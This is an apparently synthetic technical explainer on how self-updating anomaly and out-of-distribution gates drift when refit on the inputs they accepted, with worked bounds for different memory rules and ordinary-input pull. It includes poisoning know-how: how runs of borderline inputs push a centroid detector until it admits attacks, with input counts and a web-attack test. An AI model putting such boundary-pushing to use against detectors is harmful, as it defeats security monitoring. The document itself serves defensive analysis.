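# How an out-of-distribution gate drifts when it is refit on the data it accepted, and how to anchor it

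## What a self-updating gate is and how its reference can creep

An out-of-distribution gate is a rule that compares each new input with a reference set and admits the input only if the two are similar enough. The reference set is either stored examples of ordinary data or a few statistics computed from them. Engineers also call the gate an anomaly detector, a novelty detector or an outlier detector. Network monitors use gates to pick out traffic that may carry an attack, login systems use them to tell a user's typing from an impostor's, and image classifiers use them to withhold predictions on pictures unlike their training data. A gate's accepted region is the set of inputs it would admit at a given moment.

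Some gates stay fixed after deployment, while others update themselves in a loop. A self-updating gate scores each input against a reference set and compares the score with a threshold. If the input passes, the gate sends it to the system behind it and saves a copy for the next refit, which recomputes the reference set, its statistics or the threshold. Most designs keep no record of inputs that fail. After the refit, new inputs go through a slightly different gate.

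Over many refits the accepted region can move, shrink or widen a lot, even if no single refit changes it noticeably. This cumulative change is called creep when it leads the gate to accept inputs that the original gate would have rejected, or to reject inputs that it should accept.

### Centres, neighbours and quantiles

The simplest gate has a centre and a radius. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study the version common in computer security: the centre $c$ is the mean of the stored points, and the gate rejects an input $x$ if its distance from $c$ exceeds a radius $r$. Refitting after each admission takes one line of arithmetic. If the gate remembers everything, the number of points $n$ goes up by one each time and the centre becomes

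$$c' = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)c + \frac{1}{n}\,x.$$

If the memory length $n$ is fixed, the new point $x$ replaces an old point $x_{\text{old}}$, and the centre moves to $c' = c + (x - x_{\text{old}})/n$. The replaced point may be the oldest, a random one, or the one nearest to $x$. A gate can also avoid storing points by using the centre $c$ in place of $x_{\text{old}}$, which gives $c' = c + (x - c)/n$.

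A nearest-neighbour gate stores its reference examples. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), these are feature vectors from a trained neural network, and an input's score is the distance from its feature vector to the $k$-th nearest stored vector. The accepted region can have any shape and can consist of separate pieces. The threshold is typically set to accept about 95 per cent of ordinary data.

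This way of choosing a cut-off is a quantile threshold, and it works with any score. It sorts the scores of $n$ reference points from most to least ordinary and cuts at position $n(1-\alpha)$, so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the reference set falls outside. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses it for its nearest-neighbour gate. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes conformal anomaly detection, which adds a guarantee. This method scores a separate calibration set of known normal data, then gives each new input a p-value based on the rank of its score among the calibration scores. A gate that rejects inputs with p-values of at most $\alpha$ will reject at most a fraction $\alpha$ of ordinary inputs on average, whatever detector produced the scores. The guarantee requires the calibration data and new ordinary inputs to be exchangeable,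 meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. We can therefore rely on it to limit the false-alarm rate (the fraction of ordinary inputs that the gate rejects) only as long as someone can confirm that the calibration set meets this condition.

### Why anyone refits

For example, a gate might check a single number whose ordinary values follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gate's centre starts at 0, its radius is 3 and its memory is 1,000 points. It initially admits everything between −3 and 3, and its false-alarm rate is 0.27 per cent, or about one ordinary input in 370. If the mean of the ordinary data moves to 1, a frozen gate wrongly rejects 2.3 per cent of them, more than eight times as many as before. At a mean of 2, it wrongly rejects 16 per cent.

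Ordinary data change over time. Kloft and Laskov point to network traffic, which varies with the time of day, and to system calls, which depend on the programs running. Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *CANDI*, add drifting sensors and ageing systems. If a detector isn't adapted after a change of operating regime, it can keep raising false alarms. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending the detector's decisions until it has training data from normal operation in the new regime. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that detectors with stale calibration raised false alarms at nearly twice the intended rate.

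Refitting on the gate's own verdicts can also work well. Kim and colleagues compared a fixed detector with M2N2, an earlier method that updates the detector on the test samples it has classed as normal. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal sample. On SWaT, a set of sensor readings from a water-treatment testbed, M2N2 raised AUROC from 0.827 to 0.891. Their own method, CANDI, did about equally well on SWaT and better on several server-monitoring datasets, partly because it also learns from rejected inputs that closely resemble known normal ones.

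Those rejected inputs contain much of the information about a change. If the ordinary data in the example jump to a mean of 2, the admitted ones average only about 1.7, so the centre at first moves toward 1.7 instead of 2. If they jump to 8, the gate rejects almost everything and has almost nothing to refit on. A gate that learns only from what it admits will follow gradual change, whatever its cause.

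### One step, and then many

Suppose an input arrives at exactly 3, the edge of the accepted region, and the gate admits it. With the rule $c' = c + (x-c)/n$, the centre moves from 0 to 3/1,000 = 0.003, so the accepted region now runs from −2.997 to 3.003. Kloft and Laskov measure such movement as displacement $D$, the distance the centre has travelled in a given direction divided by the radius. Here $D$ = 0.001. The shift would go unnoticed because ordinary inputs alone move the centre around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.022, about seven times the size of the step.

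The gate initially rejects an input at 3.5 because it is too far from the centre. It will accept that input once the centre has moved to 0.5, a shift of one sixth of the radius. Each accepted input moves the centre by at most 0.003, so this takes at least 167 refits. The radius, the memory and the rule stay the same throughout. The shift also moves the other edge, so the gate now rejects an input at −2.8 that it used to accept, because that input is 3.3 from the new centre.

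In practice the number of refits is larger, because ordinary inputs pull the centre back. The number also depends on the gate's memory, since the worst-case displacement grows in proportion to the number of refits if the memory has a fixed length, but only logarithmically if the gate keeps all its past data.

A nearest-neighbour gate can change more abruptly, at least locally. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a memory bank that holds the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) and a cut-off distance of 1. The point (2, 2) is 1.41 away from its nearest stored neighbour, so the gate rejects it. Adding the single point (2.5, 2.5) to the bank reduces that distance to 0.71, and (2, 2) passes.

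Their method, AdaODD, stores inputs it classes as outliers as well as those it classes as ordinary. The example shows why it multiplies distances to stored outliers by a penalty factor. Inputs classed as ordinary carry no penalty, but they enter the bank only if they clear the threshold by a chosen margin. This margin keeps out many borderline inputs, but AdaODD still measures it against a bank that earlier admissions have altered.

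### The gate supplies its own evidence

Balachandran attributes the problem to the gate judging each input against the same bank that the input will join if admitted. For example, a conformal threshold's guarantee depends on calibration data known to be normal. After a few refits, the calibration set contains whatever the gate has accepted, and the only evidence that those inputs are normal is that the gate accepted them.

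Biometric logins can have the same feedback loop. Many of these systems update a user's stored reference after each accepted login, because faces age and typing habits change. *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems* (Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, 2012) describes two ways this can fail. If impostors' samples get into the reference, it drifts away from the user and the system becomes more likely to accept other impostors. The update can also skip too many genuine samples, leaving the reference out of date as the user changes.

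They tested nine update schemes on the typing of 51 people, with 400 samples each over eight sessions and impostors making 30 per cent of the attempts. Never updating ranked last overall. A scheme that kept the original reference beside an ever-growing one and used whichever matched better ranked close to last, and it accepted the most impostors. The overall ranking is a crude sum of ranks over several error measures.

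Updating a gate after deployment is much safer when the evidence comes from a source other than the gate itself. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) proves that p-values from a continually updated calibration set stay valid if the true status of each past input arrives promptly and in full. In *Learning After Model Deployment*, Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025) let a classifier add new classes during use. They update the mean of each new class with the same running average as the centre above, but only after a person or another knowledgeable agent names the input's class. Accepting an input therefore does not move the mean by itself, though a wrong label can still do damage.

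### When the gate selects training data

Often the gate decides which inputs a continually learning model may train on. As the gate's reference creeps towards new inputs, the model then learns from a wider range of data. The feedback is more direct if the gate's score depends on the model, because the model then serves as the reference set and every training step refits the gate.

*Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) tested this arrangement on a stream of corrupted photographs from 100 known classes, mixed with pictures of textures that belonged to none of them. The type of corruption changed every 100 batches. Training made the model more confident on images that the filter accepted and less confident on images that it rejected. A filter based on the original, unadapted model wrongly rejected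 more than half of the photographs from known classes. A filter based on the model being trained was accurate for about 300 batches, but then its errors accumulated because training made the model even less confident on images it was already unsure of. The range of images the filter accepted shrank, and it wrongly rejected more and more photographs from the known classes.

In the opposite case, a learner absorbs foreign data. *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?* (Ardic and Koyuncu, 2026) simulates radio receivers that learn the normal background power around them and should raise an alarm at an unauthorised transmitter. Without a gate, the alarm score fell below its threshold roughly 150 samples after the transmitter came on, because the learner had come to treat the signal as background. A gate on the learner's training samples kept the alarm going for all 800 samples of the transmission.

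Then they let the transmitter's received power climb slowly to 1.8 dB over 1,200 samples. It stayed under the gating thresholds in every run, and the gated learner's background estimate ended up 1.73 dB too high. The gate missed the climb because it compares each reading with the current estimate, which rises along with the signal. The signal rises by 0.0015 dB per sample and the learner's memory is about 67 samples, so the readings run only about 0.1 dB ahead of the estimate, too little to stand out from noise with a standard deviation of 1 dB.

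Ardic and Koyuncu also tried a learner that extrapolates the background's own trend while the gate is closed. After the 800-sample transmission it recovered in about 50 samples, while the plain gated learner needed 306 because its estimate was out of date by then. The extrapolating learner did worse on the slow climb, reaching 1.84 dB and overshooting to 2.01 dB, because a learner that tracks gradual change better also tracks a gradual intrusion more readily.

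### Neighbouring problems

A wrong admission is a mistake about one input, while creep is a change in the gate itself. Every gate admits some inputs wrongly. A foreign input at 2.5 passes the example gate whether or not the gate refits. If the gate does refit, the centre moves by 0.0025, and later inputs dilute the effect. Creep can occur even when the original gate would have accepted every input. Suppose all inputs in a long run lie between −3 and 3 but skew towards 3. The centre is an average of these inputs, so it can move by up to a full radius, and the upper edge can go from 3 to nearly 6.

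A cap on errors per batch does not rule out creep either, as Balachandran points out. A gate might admit one wrong input in every tenth batch and nothing in the other nine. Its average share of wrong admissions per batch would be 10 per cent, which may look tolerable, but every input it added to the bank would be wrong.

Legitimate drift is a real change in the ordinary data, and the gate should follow it. If the data's mean moves to 0.5, the gate's centre should move there too, and an input at 3.5 should pass. The gate ends up in the same state as after 167 borderline admissions, so you can't tell from its position alone which of the two happened. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) calls this difficulty "drift-anomaly ambiguity". It gives the example of a person who starts to run, whose heartbeat changes in rate and regularity although nothing is wrong.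 Balachandran proves that in some cases no method can separate drift from contamination without labels.

A badly set threshold is wrong from the first input. With a radius of 4, the example gate accepts an input of 3.5 on the day of deployment, and with a radius of 2 it rejects 4.6 per cent of ordinary inputs. Refits don't cause these errors, so stopping them doesn't help. An engineer can find the fault before deployment by running vetted data through the gate. A gate that later creeps may pass the same test, and stopping its refits halts the creep but doesn't return the accepted region to its original position.

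## How memory length sets the speed of creep

A run of 167 borderline inputs can move the example gate's centre by half a unit. A longer run can move it further, by an amount that depends mainly on what the gate does with its old data. In the worst case, which is also the simplest to analyse, every admitted input sits exactly on the edge of the accepted region, always on the same side, and no ordinary inputs arrive in between to pull the centre back. The gate refits after each admission, and its radius stays fixed.

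Researchers found this problem while designing detectors for viruses and network intrusions. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) credits the first analysis, which covered a gate that keeps all its data, to Nelson in 2005 and to Nelson and Joseph in 2006. Kloft and Laskov later proved the same bound differently and extended the analysis to gates that discard old points. These researchers were concerned with attackers, but the arithmetic is the same if the inputs come from a failing sensor.

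### Keeping every point

Suppose the gate starts with $n$ stored points and never deletes any. The $k$-th borderline input brings the total to $n+k$, so it makes up $1/(n+k)$ of the new average. It lies one radius from the old centre, which means that the centre moves by $1/(n+k)$ of a radius. After $i$ inputs the displacement is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

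The logarithm comes from comparing the sum with the area under the curve $1/x$. Each term $1/(n+k)$ is smaller than the area between $n+k-1$ and $n+k$, and these areas add up to $\ln(n+i) - \ln n$. The bound holds for any stream of inputs because the gate rejects everything more than a radius from its centre, which limits the step that any admitted input can produce.

Solving for the number of inputs gives

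$$i \ge n\,(e^{D}-1).$$

The number of inputs needed to move the centre therefore grows exponentially with the distance, because the early inputs stay in the memory and each new one moves the centre less. Once the example gate holds 10,000 points, a borderline input moves its centre by 0.0003, a tenth as far as the first one did.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, also consider a gate that refits only $T$ times, each time on a batch of admitted inputs. The gate scores every input in a batch against the same centre, so one refit always moves the centre by less than a radius, however large the batch. If a batch enlarges the memory from $M_{\text{old}}$ to $M_{\text{new}}$ points, the centre moves by at most $1 - M_{\text{old}}/M_{\text{new}}$ radii. Adding up $T$ such steps, for a memory that grows from $n$ to $M$ points, gives

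$$D \le T\left(1-\left(\frac{n}{M}\right)^{1/T}\right).$$

With ten refits, moving the example gate's centre by one radius takes at least 1,868 inputs, and moving it by three radii takes at least about 34,400. More frequent refits lower these minimums towards the logarithmic bound's values of 1,718 and 19,086. Refitting less often therefore slows creep somewhat, mostly over long distances.

### Keeping a fixed number

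Now let the memory length stay at $n$, with the rule $c' = c + (x-c)/n$. A borderline input is always one radius from the centre, so every step is $1/n$ of a radius, and

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

The thousandth input moves the centre as far as the first did. Kloft and Laskov call this result "surprisingly pessimistic", since the only difference from the previous rule is that $n$ no longer grows. For the example gate, the two laws give these figures:

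| Displacement | Position of the centre | Inputs needed, fixed memory | Inputs needed, full memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 radius | 0.5 | 167 | 181 |
| 1 radius | 3 | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 2 radii | 6 | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 3 radii | 9 | 3,000 | 19,086 |

Once the centre has moved more than two radii, the old and new accepted regions no longer overlap, so the gate rejects every input it accepted on its first day. Full memory makes a shift this large much harder to reach, but it does little against small ones. Moving the centre by half a unit takes only 14 more inputs than with a fixed memory. Full memory offers substantial protection only when the foreign inputs lie far outside the original region, or when the gate has collected a very large number of ordinary points.

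Lengthening the fixed memory slows creep in direct proportion. With a memory of 10,000 points instead of 1,000, each displacement takes ten times as many inputs. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large memory as a practical compromise.

### Which point to discard

Kloft and Laskov call the rule $c' = c + (x-c)/n$ "average-out". A gate that stores its points, instead of only the centre, needs a rule for which point to drop.

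If the gate drops a stored point at random, the expected step is again $1/n$ of a radius, because the expected value of a randomly chosen point is the mean of the stored points, which is the centre. Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected displacement is exactly $i/n$. Individual steps vary. In the example, they initially average 0.003, with a standard deviation of about 0.001.

Many gates drop the oldest point. Kloft and Laskov treat this rule by analogy with average-out, since in both cases the gate's next deletion is known in advance, and they conclude that it is no safer. A direct calculation shows that it is worse. During the first 1,000 borderline inputs, the points leaving the memory are the original ordinary ones, which average 0 wherever the centre has moved to. Each step is therefore $(c + r - 0)/n$ instead of $r/n$, and it grows as the centre moves away. The displacement during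 this phase is

$$D_i = \left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)^{i} - 1 \approx e^{i/n}-1,$$

so the centre has moved a full radius after about 693 inputs, compared with 1,000 under average-out. Two radii take about 1,160 inputs and three take about 1,670. The exponential growth stops when the last original point has gone, and the centre then settles to a steady two radii per 1,000 inputs.

### Exponential averaging

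Average-out is the same thing as exponential averaging, a common way of smoothing a series of measurements. Writing the rule as

$$c' = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)c + \frac{1}{n}\,x$$

shows that each refit shrinks the weight of everything earlier by the same factor. An input that arrived $j$ steps ago has weight $\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{j}$. An engineer who sets a smoothing factor of 0.001 has thus chosen a memory length of 1,000, and in the worst case the centre moves one radius per 1,000 inputs. The original reference never disappears completely, but its weight falls to 37 per cent after 1,000 inputs and to 5 per cent after 3,000. That is too little to hold the centre in place.

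It may seem odd that exponential averaging, with the same $n$, creeps half as fast in the long run as a memory that drops its oldest point. The difference comes from the average age of the data. Suppose the centre creeps steadily at $v$ radii per input. A borderline point admitted $a$ inputs ago was one radius ahead of the centre at that time, so it is now $1 - va$ radii ahead. The centre is the average of these points, so the offsets must average to zero, which gives

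$$v = \frac{1}{\text{average age}}.$$

With a smoothing factor of 0.001, the data behind the centre have an average age of about 1,000 inputs. In a memory of the latest 1,000 points the average is only about 500, because ages run evenly from 0 to 1,000. Making that memory 2,000 points long matches the two averages. The centre then creeps at the same long-run speed under both rules, and both estimate it equally well when the data are ordinary. Neither rule therefore has a built-in advantage, and the long-run speed depends on the average age of the data.

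### Dropping the nearest point

The remaining rule deletes the stored point closest to the new one. This keeps the memory varied, and in the one-dimensional example it works well against a run of inputs at the edge. An input at 3 replaces a stored value already near 3, so the average hardly changes. The next borderline input then replaces the previous one, and the centre almost stops moving.

Inputs away from the edge can move such a gate faster than inputs at the edge, so Kloft and Laskov searched for the worst case numerically. They drew 100 points from a normal distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions and set the radius so that the gate would reject at most 0.1 per cent of ordinary data. At each of 500 steps they chose, from the inputs the gate would accept, the one that would shift its centre furthest in a fixed random direction, and they averaged the results over ten runs. For comparison,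 500 steps move an average-out gate by five radii and a full-memory gate by at most 1.8.

The displacement grew linearly in every case. With few dimensions, it was comparable to the full-memory gate's. The slope rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of dimensions, and in high dimensions the gate crept faster than average-out. The slope levelled off once there were more dimensions than stored points, because 100 points and one direction span at most 101 dimensions, so adding more makes no difference.

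The rule fails because even the nearest stored point is far away in high dimensions. Two points drawn from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions are typically about 14 units apart, while each is only about 10 units from the centre. So replacing the nearest neighbour can move the average as much as replacing a random point would.

Kloft and Laskov give a rough estimate of the effect. They divide the accepted region, a ball of radius $R$, into $n$ smaller balls, one around each stored point. If the small balls fill the large one, their volumes must add up to its volume. Volume grows as the $d$-th power of the radius in $d$ dimensions, so the small radius is

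$$\rho \approx \frac{R}{n^{1/d}}.$$

A new point can be about $\rho$ away from the one it replaces, which moves the centre by $\rho/n$. Average-out moves it by $R/n$, so dropping the nearest point slows creep by a factor of $n^{1/d}$. With 100 points, that factor is 10 in two dimensions, 1.8 in eight and 1.05 in a hundred. The estimate is crude, since equal balls cannot fill a larger one. It never predicts creep faster than average-out, but the simulation found faster creep in high dimensions. This can only happen if some of the deleted points lie on the side the centre is moving away from.

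In high dimensions, storing more points also helps very little beyond the usual $1/n$. With 1,000 points in a hundred dimensions, the factor is still only 1.07.

### A test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov then tested the nearest-point rule on real data. They recorded ten days of web requests at a Fraunhofer research institute and kept 2,950 as ordinary data. For foreign inputs they used 20 kinds of known attack from Metasploit, a software kit for testing a network's defences. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contains, which gives almost 17 million possible dimensions. About 250 combinations of these dimensions captured 99 per cent of the variation in a sample of 1,000 requests, but even that many is enough for the rule to lose most of its advantage.

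For each attack, the gate started with 250 ordinary requests and a radius that gave a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Every later input was hostile, and the run ended when the gate accepted the attack it had originally rejected. This took between 2 and 35 per cent as many requests as the gate started with, or at most about 88. The displacement again grew linearly, at about half the speed of the $i/n$ law. Kloft and Laskov attribute the shortfall to the approximations needed to turn a computed point into a valid web request.

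The numbers are small partly because the attacks started close to the accepted region. In a separate measurement with 1,000 training requests, the 20 kinds of attack lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside it. At half speed, a displacement of 0.18 radii takes about 36 per cent of $n$, which closely matches the slowest cases in the test.

At such short distances, full memory would not have helped much either. A displacement of 0.18 radii takes at least $0.18n$ inputs under average-out and at least $0.197n$ with full memory, about a tenth more. The test is therefore good evidence that creep is linear on real data, but it provides little evidence of full memory's exponential protection at larger distances, which is supported by the proof.

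Both laws also assume that the reference is an average. A neural network that keeps training on the inputs it accepts has no single centre, so its speed of creep must be measured separately. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites later studies by Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai of hostile training data in such neural detectors.

### What a long memory costs

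Full memory resists creep because each new point counts for less than the last, but for the same reason the gate cannot keep up with legitimate drift. Suppose the mean of the ordinary data jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. If we ignore the few new inputs that the gate rejects, the centre of the full-memory gate is at $i/(n+i)$ after $i$ inputs. With exponential averaging it is at about $1-e^{-i/n}$, and with a memory of the latest 1,000 points it is at $i/n$ until it reaches 1.

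| Part of the shift covered | Latest 1,000 points | Exponential averaging, $n$ = 1,000 | Full memory, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 500 inputs | 693 | 1,000 |
| 90 per cent | 900 | 2,300 | 9,000 |
| 99 per cent | 990 | 4,600 | 99,000 |

The memory that crept fastest in the worst case also adapts fastest to a jump in the data. With full memory, the gate adapts more slowly the longer it has been running. If it has already stored a million points when the jump comes, it needs nine million more to cover 90 per cent of the shift. With that many points stored, it behaves almost like a frozen gate, and its false-alarm rate stays high for a very long time.

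Other systems that learn from a stream have the same problem. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on predicting radio interference, finds that if a predictor keeps every sample, the influence of outdated ones fades only as $1/t$. According to *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), a continually learning model trained on its whole history moves less and less as the history grows, while one trained on a sliding window has a constant inertia, set by the length of the window.

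A memory can be too short. With only 10 points, the example gate's centre would wander with a standard deviation of about 0.2 or 0.3 on ordinary data, depending on the discard rule. Regular cycles also set a minimum memory length. *MemStream* (2021), a detector that drops its oldest stored record whenever it admits a new one, needs a memory longer than one full cycle to avoid flagging periodic changes. A daily cycle with one reading a minute would require more than 1,440 records. MemStream scores inputs by their nearest neighbours, so the formulas for a moving centre don't apply to it directly.

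*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) tested training windows of 100 to 2,000 points on a neural anomaly detector. Before the data changed, window length made little difference, mainly because the detector had already gone through initial training. After the change, the 2,000-point window adapted more slowly than the 100-point one but ended up more accurate. The 1,000-point window came second in accuracy and adapted considerably faster than the 2,000-point one. The final design combines models with windows between 1,000 and 3,000 points. None of these tests included inputs meant to push the detector off course, so they show which window length suits changing data but not how length affects creep.

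Theory on choosing a window has the same gap. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) splits the error of an estimate from the latest $r$ samples into two parts. The first is sampling noise, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{r}$. The second is the amount by which the data have changed over those $r$ samples. If the mean moves by $\delta$ per input and all constants equal 1, the total is

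$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{r}} + \delta r,$$

which is smallest at $r = (1/2\delta)^{2/3}$. A memory of 1,000 is then the best choice if the mean takes about 63,000 inputs to move by one unit. In the worst case, borderline inputs move the centre of the same gate by at least 0.003 each, about 190 times as fast as the legitimate drift it was designed to follow.

The algorithm in that paper picks $r$ from the data, without being given the speed of drift, and its error stays within a constant factor of the best achievable bound. Choosing $r$ this way could make creep worse in a gate that is refit on the inputs it accepted. A steady run of borderline inputs looks like drift, so the algorithm would tend to shorten the memory, and each later input would then move the centre further.

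## How ordinary inputs hold the accepted region in place

The growth laws for creep describe a gate that receives only borderline inputs. In practice most inputs are ordinary, and each one that the gate admits tends to pull the centre back towards the mean of the ordinary data. Suppose each arriving input sits on the leading edge of the accepted region with probability $v$, the borderline share, and is ordinary otherwise. Kloft and Laskov analysed this mixed stream for the average-out rule. They found that if the gate keeps admitting every ordinary input, the expected displacement stays below a fixed bound, however many inputs arrive.

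### Where push and pull balance

The starting centre is also the mean of the ordinary data. As before, a borderline input moves the centre forward by $1/n$ of a radius. At a displacement of $D$, an ordinary input lies, on average, $D$ radii behind the centre and moves it back by $D/n$. The expected change per arriving input is therefore

$$\Delta D = \frac{v-(1-v)D}{n}.$$

The push stays the same while the pull grows with distance, and the two cancel at $D = v/(1-v)$. Starting from zero, the expected displacement after $i$ arrivals is

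$$E(D_i) = \frac{v}{1-v}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-v}{n}\right)^{i}\right].$$

The centre covers 63 per cent of the way to the ceiling in $n/(1-v)$ arrivals and 95 per cent in three times as many.

When borderline inputs make up 5 per cent of arrivals, the ceiling on drift is 0.053 radii. The example gate's centre settles near 0.16, with a time scale of 1,053 arrivals. At 10 per cent, the ceiling is 0.111 radii, and the centre settles near 0.33 with a time scale of 1,111 arrivals. In both cases the gate keeps rejecting an input at 3.5, which it would admit after 167 borderline inputs in a row. Admitting that input permanently would require a borderline share of one seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

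A longer memory length $n$ slows the centre's approach to its resting place and reduces its random wandering there, but doesn't change the ceiling. For the example gate at a 5 per cent share, this wandering has a standard deviation of about 0.027. A gate that keeps every point has the same ceiling, but if it starts with 1,000 points it needs about 22,400 arrivals to get 95 per cent of the way there, against 3,150 with a fixed memory. The ceiling is the same because a centre at rest must equal the average of the inputs it is made from. A fraction $v$ of them lie at $c+r$ and the others average zero, so $c = v(c+r)$ in both cases.

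Kloft and Laskov checked the formula by simulating a gate with a memory of 100,000 points, ordinary data spread evenly in two dimensions, and a share of 5 per cent. The simulated centre followed the predicted curve closely over 500,000 arrivals.

The ceiling is $v/(1-v)$ instead of $v$ because the borderline inputs move with the edge. A stuck sensor always reads the same value, say 3. If it supplies 5 per cent of the inputs, the centre settles at 0.15, or 0.05 radii, and no share can take the centre past 3. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies a running mean under a similar restriction. Each input has a fixed probability of coming from an attacker, who can watch the estimate and adapt but must stay within a fixed distance of the true mean. The expected displacement then cannot exceed $v$ times that distance. At a share of 50 per cent this is half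 the distance, whereas inputs that follow the edge of a moving gate can shift it by a whole radius, even if the gate never rejects an ordinary input.

### What the gate loses at its trailing edge

A gate that has moved rejects some ordinary inputs, although Kloft and Laskov at first assume, for simplicity, that it accepts all of them wherever its centre is. With its centre at 1, the example gate accepts inputs from −2 to 4 and rejects 2.3 per cent of the ordinary ones, nearly all of them below −2. These would have pulled the centre back hardest, because they lie more than a full radius below it, so rejecting them removes 7.7 per cent of the pull.

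For standard normal data and a radius of 3, the average pull at any position $c$ has an exact formula. Write $\varphi$ for the normal density and $\Phi$ for the probability of a value below a given point. Counting a rejected input as a pull of zero, the average over all ordinary arrivals is

$$P(c) = c\,[\Phi(c+3)-\Phi(c-3)] - \varphi(c-3) + \varphi(c+3).$$

Each ordinary arrival moves the centre back by $P(c)/n$ on average, and each borderline one moves it forward by $3/n$. These movements balance at $c$ when borderline inputs make up a share $P(c)/(3+P(c))$ of all arrivals.

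| Centre | Ordinary inputs rejected | Average pull | Share that balances it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.48 | 13.8% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.92 | 23.5% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 1.27 | 29.7% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 1.44 | 32.4% |
| 2.12 | 18.9% | 1.45 | 32.5% |
| 2.5 | 30.9% | 1.38 | 31.5% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 1.10 | 26.8% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 0.39 | 11.6% |

The pull from ordinary inputs is strongest when the centre is at 2.12, about 0.71 radii out. If more than 32.5 per cent of arrivals are borderline, this pull cannot balance their push at any position, and the centre keeps drifting outward. Once the accepted region has moved past the ordinary data, almost every input the gate accepts is borderline, and each one moves the centre by a full $1/n$ of a radius, as if no ordinary inputs were arriving.

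Any smaller share has two balance points. At 10 per cent they are 0.35 and 4.11. The centre returns to 0.35 after a small disturbance, but past 4.11 the same 10 per cent keeps it moving away. Where the centre ends up can therefore depend on the gate's history as well as on the current share.

A runaway gate can also look settled. With a share of 35 per cent, the example centre covers its first unit in about 1,400 arrivals, but takes about 7,500 to get from 1.5 to 2.5 because the pull there nearly matches the push. An engineer who sees it slow to a tenth of its starting speed could easily conclude that it has reached its limit. Just below the tipping point, a chance cluster of borderline inputs can carry the centre over, and a short memory makes this more likely.

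The 32.5 per cent figure is specific to this example. For standard normal data in 100 dimensions, with the radius set to give the same initial false-alarm rate, the tipping point is near 26 per cent by a rough calculation, and the centre has moved only about 0.42 radii by then. In high dimensions, ordinary points lie close to the edge of the accepted region, so a smaller shift relative to the radius leaves many of them outside.

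### How little the false-alarm rate shows

The accepted region drifts when the gate rejects the ordinary inputs that hold it in place. The false-alarm rate measures these rejections, but for the example gate it responds strongly only when the share is already high, so it gives little early warning.

| Borderline share | Centre if the gate admits all ordinary inputs | Actual resting place | False-alarm rate there |
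|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.27% |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.31% |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.44% |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.4% |
| 30% | 1.29 | 1.53 | 7.1% |
| 35% | 1.62 | none | climbs towards 100% |

A shift of 0.333, the simple ceiling for a 10 per cent share, raises the rejection rate for ordinary inputs only from 0.27 to 0.43 per cent. Among 1,000 ordinary inputs, that is about four rejections instead of three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Among 10,000, it is 43 instead of 27, a difference of roughly three standard deviations, but the centre will have stopped moving long before that many inputs have arrived.

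The comparison also needs inputs known to be ordinary. A deployed gate provides only a total count of rejections, which includes the foreign inputs it correctly rejected.

Alarms designed to detect changes in a stream may not help much. *Online AutoML* (2026) studies learners for networks of connected devices and checks whether alarms from EDDM, a standard drift detector, coincided with contaminated samples. None did when the contamination consisted of false labels, and few did when it consisted of added noise. In one case with a contamination rate of 0.4, only one of 24 alarms fell on a contaminated sample. This comparison can miss alarms that contaminated samples set off later, so it is weak evidence that the detector failed to react. It does suggest that the timing of an alarm is little help in deciding which inputs to distrust.

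### Stopping at a false-alarm limit

Even a faint signal helps if the gate acts on it. In Kloft and Laskov's second model, ordinary inputs count only if they fall inside the current accepted region, and the false-alarm rate has a limit $a$. If the rate exceeds $a$, the gate returns to a safe state, with its centre back where it started. In their preprint, updating also stops for a time after this reset.

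As long as the gate stays within the limit, it rejects at most a fraction $a$ of ordinary inputs, and this can weaken the pull in two ways. The rejected inputs no longer draw the centre back from $D$, which costs at most $aD$ per ordinary arrival. Those that remain also average slightly ahead of the starting point, by at most $a$ radii, because the missing ones lay behind. Adding both losses to the earlier balance gives an expected change of at most

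$$\frac{v+a(1-v)-(1-v)(1-a)D}{n},$$

and hence the ceiling

$$E(D) \le \frac{v+a(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-a)}.$$

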